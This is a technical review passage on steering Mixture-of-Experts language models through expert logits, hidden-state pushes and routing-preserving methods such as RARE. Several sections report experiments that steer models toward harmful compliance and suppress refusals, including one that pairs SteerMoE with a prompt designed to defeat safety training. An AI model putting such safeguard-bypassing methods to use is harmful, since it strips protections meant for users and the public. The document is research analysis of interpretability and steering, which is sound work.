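The matching problem is extreme across languages, because the same question in English and Swahili has few tokens in common. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (January 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B would solve maths problems better in other languages if it relied more on experts associated with English or Chinese.

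They first identified experts used mainly for one language and blocked them in early, middle or late layers. The table shows the average results for eight languages when they blocked each language's own experts.

| Layers blocked | Maths accuracy | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking early experts often made the model misread the problem, while blocking late ones made it mix languages or switch to another. For French, blocking late experts cut the share of answers in the right language from 88.0 to 3.6 percent, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.0 percent. Blocking other languages' experts had almost no effect on French. Late-layer expert selection can therefore determine the language of an answer with little effect on its accuracy.

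The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Those layers contain fewer experts tied to one language, so the researchers blocked fewer experts there.

For steering, Chen and colleagues gently raised the logits of experts in the middle layers that English and Chinese share. The increase was

λ × W × |r|

where λ is the steering strength, W the share of the expert's use that comes from the source language, and r the expert's original logit. With λ = 0.2, an expert with a logit of 2 and half of its use in English would gain 0.2. Unlike SteerMoE, this doesn't guarantee that the expert will run.

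| Source language | Bengali | Swahili | French | Spanish | Japanese | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.6 | 52.8 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| English | 86.4 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 55.2 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 81.5 |

The average gain was 1.9 percentage points with English as the source and 0.7 with Chinese. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reported a similar gain of 1.6 points for the same model. Swahili accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain from English. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, as would happen if each language were tested on 125 problems, so most of the other gains probably amount to one or two more problems solved.

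Chen and colleagues conclude that steering works best between related languages. The table doesn't support this well, because German is closely related to English but gained nothing from steering. Chen and colleagues also found that steering early or late layers made results worse, which shows that depth matters. Boosting random experts in the middle layers would show whether the experts' association with English matters too.

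Chen and colleagues were trying to give other languages better access to experts that help with the task, not to change the language of the answer. Their gains therefore need not conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that routers in the middle layers have little information about language. Athmaram and colleagues couldn't steer language in the middle layers either. They found that only 3 of 16 middle layers clearly separated languages by expert, although they checked the separation at a single token position.

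Most gains may have been small because the middle layers carry only weak information about language. If French and English questions already use much the same experts there, steering can make little difference. Swahili relies more on its own experts, so steering towards the shared ones may have helped it more.

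## What happens when the hidden state is pushed instead?

Pushing a token's hidden state toward an expert's router row can select that expert, but it also changes other experts' scores and the input of every expert that runs. Researchers have seldom tested such pushes, and the test that looked at written text used a small, unusual model. They have more evidence on the reverse approach, which edits the hidden state while keeping the same experts running.

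### How a push changes the scores

Let rⱼ be expert j's router row. A push of strength a adds a times that row to the hidden state:

h′ = h + a rⱼ

After the push, expert i's logit is

rᵢ · h′ = rᵢ · h + a (rᵢ · rⱼ)

Expert i's logit therefore changes by a (rᵢ · rⱼ). For expert j itself, the change is a times the squared length of its row. When a is positive, another expert's logit rises if its row is less than 90° from rⱼ, falls if it is more than 90° away, and stays the same only if the rows are perpendicular.

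The toy router from the first section selects two of four experts for the hidden state (2, 1, 1). The table compares logit steering with pushing this hidden state toward expert 2.

| | Router row | Original logit | Push toward expert 2, a = 1.2 | Add 0.6 to expert 2's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Expert 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
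| Expert 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Experts that run | | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Their input | | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2.2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |

The push raises expert 3's logit half as much as expert 2's, because r₃ · r₂ is 0.5. Both overtake expert 1, which had the largest gate weight before the push and is no longer selected, although its own logit hasn't changed. With logit steering, expert 2 replaces expert 3, expert 1 stays, and the input doesn't change.

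Pushing the hidden state toward expert 2 gives experts 1 and 3 the highest logits if a is below 1, and experts 2 and 3 if a is above 1. No edit to the hidden state can make experts 1 and 2 run together. Expert 3's row is the average of their rows, so its logit always lies between theirs.

Real routers usually allow more freedom, since a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has room for 128 rows that are not combinations of one another. In that case, moving the hidden state along the part of rⱼ that is perpendicular to all the other rows changes expert j's logit and no other. But the edit may have to be very large. Suppose a router has two experts with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The shortest edit that raises the second logit by 1 is about 1.1 long, but it raises the first logit by more, about 1.1. Raising the second logit by 1 without changing the first takes an edit of (0, 10), which is about nine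 times as long.

### Effects on inputs and later layers

In the toy example, expert 3 runs both before and after the push, but its input changes from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 2.2, 1), so its output may change too. This side effect can be large in real models. A push toward an expert changes the part of the input that lies along that expert's router row, and Ahrac and colleagues found that an expert's output in OLMoE depends unusually strongly on that part.

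Many models also normalise the hidden state before routing, so a push made before that step shrinks the other numbers in the hidden state. If normalisation returned the pushed vector (2, 2.2, 1) to its original length, it would become roughly (1.56, 1.72, 0.78). The third number falls by about a fifth, although the push did not change it directly.

The edit also affects later layers, because they receive both the added vector and whatever the experts computed from it. Zhang and colleagues added a steering vector at 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers and measured how far the router logits moved from those of the unedited model. They used cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of logits point in the same direction. The distance was 0.04 at layer 17 and 0.12 at layer 27.

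The push persists in later layers but doesn't keep selecting related experts, because, as Ye and colleagues found, each layer's router responds to different directions. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. A push that raised one expert's logit by 1.2 would then move the logit of an unrelated expert in a later layer by about 0.03, if the two experts' router rows were equally long. Pushing a token along a whole expert path therefore takes a separate vector at every layer, and each vector adds to the changes passed on to later layers.

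Four conditions would separate the effect of the new experts from that of the new input:

| | Original input | Edited input |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | Unmodified model | Routing-preserving steering |
| New experts | Logit steering | Push |

Comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of the input, and comparing the two in a column shows the effect of the experts. No study of behaviour discussed here has tested the same edit in all four cells, but several have compared two.

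### Themed text from a small experimental model

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports a direct test of a push on written text. The paper introduces a layer that takes a weighted sum of its experts' outputs instead of using top-k routing. The weights depend on the token's hidden state, and many can be exactly zero. The experts share most of their parameters, so a layer with hundreds of them is no larger than an ordinary feed-forward network.

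For the steering test, the researchers trained a model based on GPT-2 with 2,048 experts in every layer. They picked an expert and added its cluster centre (apparently the counterpart of a router row) to every token's hidden state before the expert layer. The model then continued the prompt "The biggest issue of today's world is".

Without steering, eight continuations covered subjects such as the internet, food production, immigration and political division. With the hidden state pushed toward an expert for weather and climate, nearly all the continuations discussed temperatures, rain or sunshine. Pushes toward other experts produced text about police violence and foreign politics. Two of the unsteered continuations mentioned climate, but as a political problem, whereas many of those steered toward the weather and climate expert read like weather forecasts. At least one of these also contained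 an invented word, so the push may have made the text less fluent.

The researchers chose the four illustrated experts by hand. They report that many others did not steer the text toward any recognisable theme. With 2,048 experts in each layer, a few clear cases don't show that a typical expert would produce a theme, and the paper gives no success rate.

The test also doesn't show that expert selection produced the themes. A vector that resembles the hidden states of weather-related tokens could make any language model write about weather, even one without experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* notes that researchers first proposed adding vectors to hidden states as a way to direct a model's topic. A useful control would keep the routing weights produced by the push but leave the experts' inputs unedited. If the weather theme disappeared, the edited inputs would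 be the theme's likely cause.

Such a control might also explain why the themes reached the text here but not when Athmaram and colleagues forced Qwen3-30B-A3B onto a money path. They changed only which experts were selected, while pushing the hidden state also alters the experts' input, which may carry the topic into the text. But the two models differ so much in size and design that the comparison is weak evidence.

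### Later tests of pushes

Ye and colleagues suggested in April 2026 that editing the router-visible component could steer expert selection without corrupting the rest of the hidden state. They didn't test the idea on a model's behaviour and left open whether the separation would survive in its output. The edit leaves the router-blind component unchanged at that layer, but it still changes the experts' input, and the next layer receives a mixture of their outputs.

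Pina and De Silva later tested a push in a standard MoE model, to save energy rather than to control behaviour, in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026). A computer processing many texts at once has to load every expert that any token needs, so they tried to make tokens in OLMoE share experts by adding a direction from the router matrix to the hidden state that enters the expert layer. They limited how far the model's next-token probabilities could move from those of the unmodified model.

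With 64 texts at a time, the best version of this steering reduced the number of experts in use by only 3.2 percent. A simpler method, which replaced a token's expert directly whenever a suitable alternative had a nearly equal logit, reduced the number by 12.3 percent within the same limit. Direct replacement could make these swaps one at a time, while pushing the hidden state moves many logits together.

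Pina and De Silva also tried changing only the router's input and leaving the experts' input unchanged. This worked as well as the full push. In terms of the four conditions, this compares logit steering with a push, and changing the experts' input as well made no useful difference. But they measured the number of experts in use, which depends directly on selection, and they allowed only a small change in the output. A test of honesty or topic could give a different result.

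*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* shows how pushes toward two experts can interfere. In that paper's small model, the researchers steered a token's routing position, but not the experts' input, toward time words and a second category at once:

| Second category | Where the two experts are | Time words, alone → together | Second category, alone → together |
|---|---|---|---|
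| Place names | Same layer | +567% → +41% | +44% → +35% |
| Numbers | Different layers | +567% → +513% | +19% → +18% |

When both experts were in the same layer, the effect on time words almost disappeared. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that moving the position toward one expert changes its similarity to every expert in that layer, much as a push toward rⱼ changes the logit of every expert whose row isn't perpendicular to it. When the experts were in different layers, the two pushes barely affected each other. Logit steering avoids this direct interference because a bias on one expert's logit doesn't change the others, although the experts still compete for the same places and gate weights.

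### Steering with the same experts

Zhang and colleagues started from the opposite aim in August 2026. Their method, RARE (router-agnostic representation engineering), removes the part of a steering vector that could affect routing. It works in five steps:

1. Run the model on examples of a wanted behaviour and an unwanted one, and record the hidden states that enter each router.
2. Choose the layers where the average hidden states of the two sets differ most in direction.
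3. Calculate a steering vector u for each of these layers. The simplest choice is the difference between the two averages.
4. Remove the router-visible component of u and add the rest to the hidden state.
5. At selected layers, undo any routing changes that earlier edits have caused.

Suppose the steering vector in the toy model is (0, 1.2, 2). Adding it to (2, 1, 1) gives (2, 2.2, 3), and experts 2 and 3 run, just as they did after the push. Only the third number has no effect on the router, so RARE would reduce the vector to (0, 0, 2). The hidden state would then become (2, 1, 3), and experts 1 and 3 would run with their original gate weights.

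The fifth step needs a second, unedited run of the model for comparison. If h⁰ is the hidden state at a later layer in the unedited run and h′ is the one in the edited run, RARE replaces h′ with

h̃ = h⁰ + P (h′ − h⁰)

where P removes the router-visible component at that layer. Every logit then returns to its original value, because W P = 0 and so W h̃ = W h⁰. If the toy router were at this later layer, with h⁰ = (2, 1, 1) and h′ = (1, 2, 4), the difference would be (−1, 1, 3). RARE would keep only (0, 0, 3) and pass on (2, 1, 4).

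The correction worked as intended in Mixtral. In most of the last 16 layers, the cosine distance between the edited and unedited logits was below 0.00001, and the largest remaining distance was 0.004. Without the projection and correction, the distance in these layers was between 0.04 and 0.12.

### Why ordinary steering failed on Mixtral

Zhang and colleagues developed RARE after testing four standard steering methods on Mixtral. The methods succeeded in 9.5 percent of cases on average. When they kept the unedited model's routing decisions and applied the same methods again, the average rose to 51.8 percent.

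One steering vector changes both the experts' input and which experts are selected, while another changes only the input. Comparing the two suggests that the change of experts largely cancelled the intended effect. One possible reason is that the steering vectors came from hidden states that had passed through the original experts, and other experts may process the edited input differently.

But these changes of experts were accidental, and nobody had chosen the new experts for their connection to the behaviour. In the experiments of Athmaram and colleagues, a random path suppressed digits while a chosen path produced far more of them, so changing experts deliberately could still be useful even though the accidental changes were harmful.

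Ordinary steering sometimes works in MoE models. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports strong effects on refusals in three of them, including Mixtral, without protection for routing. The two studies applied their vectors differently, and steering at many layers might cause more rerouting than a carefully chosen edit at one layer.

A second comparison by Zhang and colleagues used their best steering vectors with and without RARE's projection and correction. Protecting the routing made steering toward harmful compliance more effective in all six models they tested. Their result supports the Mixtral finding, with two reservations:

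- They tuned the strength of each vector for the version with protected routing and then used the same strength without it. The unprotected version might have worked better at another strength.
- RARE's correction resets the router-visible component of the experts' input as well as the routing. Some of the benefit could come from restoring that input, which matters to the experts whether or not the selection changes.

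If the first Mixtral test fixed only the routing decisions and left the edited hidden states unchanged, it avoids the second problem. That would make it the cleaner evidence that accidental rerouting weakens steering, though it covers only one model.

### Does routing follow content more than behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that routing mainly follows the content of a request, and that a model can behave differently while using much the same path through its experts. They support this with three probes, each comparing a change of behaviour with a change of content. They measured the difference in routing with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions over experts are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

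The first probe gave models a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request, and compared these with refusals of different requests. The second used requests for code or translation, with and without a prefix that encourages refusal. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones similar in topic and wording.

| Change in behaviour or intent | Divergence | Change in content | Divergence |
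|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance, gpt-oss-20b | 0.043 | Refusals of different requests | 0.247 |
| Refusal or compliance, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.014 | Refusals of different requests | 0.349 |
| Refusal or compliance, DeepSeek-V2 | 0.005 | Refusals of different requests | 0.031 |
| Code requests with or without prefix | 0.010 | Code or translation, both with prefix | 0.338 |
| Translation requests with or without prefix | 0.035 | Code or translation, neither with prefix | 0.415 |
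| Harmful request or harmless rewrite | 0.101 | Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.236 |

Content made the larger difference in every comparison. The first probe is the most striking. A refusal and a compliant reply use different words, while refusals of different requests often share stock phrases, so routing based mainly on token identity should have produced the opposite result. The request apparently shapes the routing of the reply, which is further evidence against premise 1 of the argument for limited control, that routing depends on token identity and syntax.

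Another measure from the same probe separates behaviour from content less clearly. The researchers also counted how many of a layer's eight most heavily used experts stayed the same. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a refusal and a compliant reply shared 7.18 of the eight on average, and refusals of different requests shared 6.71. Changing the behaviour therefore replaced 0.82 of these experts, and changing the content replaced 1.29. By this count, behaviour had almost two-thirds as much effect as content, although the divergences differ by a factor of about 26.

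The second probe can't separate the effect of meaning from that of vocabulary. The code requests included Python function signatures and the translation requests came from a collection of Cherokee and English sentences, so the two groups must differ in many of their tokens. The comparison with and without the prefix covered only the tokens of the request itself, which were identical in both versions, so divergence would probably be low even if routing depended heavily on token identity. Those tokens also come before the reply, and a decision to refuse may affect routing more at the end of the prompt or the start of the answer.

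In the third probe, changing the intent produced a divergence 43 percent as large as that for random harmful pairs, which is not negligible. Some of it must come from wording, since the pairs replaced "steal someone's identity" with "get a legal identity", for example. The probe doesn't show how much, so it can't establish that intent has little effect on routing.

### Small differences in routing can still matter

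All these figures are averages over tokens and layers, which can hide a large change in a few places. gpt-oss-20b has 24 expert layers, so if routing differed completely at one layer and matched exactly at the other 23, the average divergence would be 1/24, or about 0.042. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same value for refusal and compliance in this model.

Fayyaz and colleagues found large risk differences for some gpt-oss-20b experts, which suggests that such differences are concentrated in a few experts. Both results can be true if refusals and unsafe replies use most experts equally but differ sharply in their use of a few.

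The size of a natural difference in expert use also does not determine the effect of a deliberate change. A model may use nearly the same experts when it refuses and when it complies, yet forcing it to use different experts could change its decision, as happened in the *MASCing* experiments.

### Truthfulness and facts without rerouting

The probes concern how models normally route text. Zhang and colleagues also tested what RARE can change while routing stays nearly the same. Besides harmful compliance, they studied truthfulness and individual facts in six models: Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and two Phi models.

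For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions. They built steering vectors from 200 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and tested them on 200 others. A model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than every false one.

The experiment on facts used 200 entries from CounterFact, each of which replaces a correct answer with a false one. Each entry had its own vector, built from five phrasings of the question, each followed by the old answer and by the new one. The edit succeeded if the model then preferred the new answer. A question about a related fact, whose answer should have stayed the same, tested for side effects.

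The table gives averages over the six models. RepE is an established steering method that doesn't protect routing. The other five rows show different ways of calculating the vector, all with RARE's protection.

| Steering vector | TruthfulQA: true answer preferred | CounterFact: new answer preferred | CounterFact: related fact unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
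| Difference of averages | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Linear classifier | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| Main directions of variation | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| Affine Gaussian | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

The affine Gaussian method starts with the difference of averages and adjusts it for how hidden states vary within each set of examples. It raised the TruthfulQA score from 41.0 to 58.6 percent, or by about 35 questions out of 200. All six models improved, by 12.5 to 23.5 percentage points.

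This is good evidence that a model's preference for true answers can change substantially while it uses nearly the same experts. It is less clear that the preference reflects honesty, because the models only chose between ready-made answers. The true answers may also differ from the false ones in style, for example by being more cautious, and steering could favour that style.

The results also don't show how much protecting the routing contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested the affine Gaussian vectors without protection only for harmful compliance. On TruthfulQA, the methods being compared differ from RepE in both the steering vector and the treatment of routing. The choice of vector clearly matters, since scores with the same protection ranged from 43.8 to 58.6 percent across vectors. The lowest score came from using the main directions of variation, which is probably the closest match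 to RepE because both rely on principal components, and it was only 1.6 points above RepE's.

On CounterFact, the model preferred the new answer in 96.3 percent of cases, up from 16.8 percent, but the related fact survived in only 22.9 percent, down from 85.0 percent. For instance, if an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model might also place other Paris landmarks there. The vectors may therefore have promoted the new answer wherever it was plausible, without changing the model's knowledge of the edited subject. Linear discriminant analysis preserved the related fact more often, but still in fewer than half of the cases.

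Keeping the same experts didn't protect the models' general ability either. During the tests of harmful compliance, average accuracy on a 228-question sample of MMLU fell from 77.8 percent to 67.8 percent with RARE, 65.7 percent with RepE, and 64.5 percent with SteerMoE, the opposing approach that changes experts directly. RARE had the smallest loss, but ten points is a considerable drop for a method designed to preserve the model's normal computation.

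### Does behaviour need a change of experts?

Zhang and colleagues have shown that some behaviour can change without rerouting, at least by the measures they used. This is less surprising given how few directions a router responds to. In Mixtral, RARE's projection would remove only about 0.2 percent of the squared length of a steering vector in a random direction. Almost any property that hidden states represent would be partly represented in the directions that remain.

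Ordinary steering vectors can still affect routing despite the small number of visible directions, because even a small visible component can change which experts are selected. In the toy model, adding (0, 1.2, 50) leads to the same experts as adding (0, 1.2, 0), although the visible component makes up less than 0.1 percent of the longer vector's squared length. The visible components of real steering vectors may also be larger than chance would predict, since routers tend to respond to the positions where hidden states hold their largest values.

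Researchers could test whether behaviour depends mainly on the router-blind component by steering with each component separately while holding the experts fixed. They could also remove an equal number of random directions from the vector instead of the router-visible ones. If both vectors worked equally well with fixed experts, the projection would matter only because it prevents rerouting. RARE's published tests don't include these controls.

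The factual edits also make it hard to separate content neatly from behaviour. Whether the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris or Rome is a question of content, yet RARE changed the preferred answer in nearly every case without intentionally changing the choice of experts. Success with fixed routing therefore shows that information affecting the answer, whether it concerns content or behaviour, can reach the experts through directions the router ignores. It can't show that behaviour is more independent of routing than content is.

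RARE's success also doesn't show that deliberate rerouting fails. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out experts associated with a behaviour. In their comparison on harmful compliance, SteerMoE was somewhat less effective than RARE on average but more effective on two of the six models. They combined SteerMoE with a prompt designed to defeat safety training, so its results don't isolate the effect of expert selection.

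Athmaram and colleagues provide the complementary case by changing a model's output through its experts without editing the hidden state directly. A single model can thus respond to both kinds of intervention. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to apply both to the same model and behaviour, tune each separately, and limit both to the same loss of general ability.
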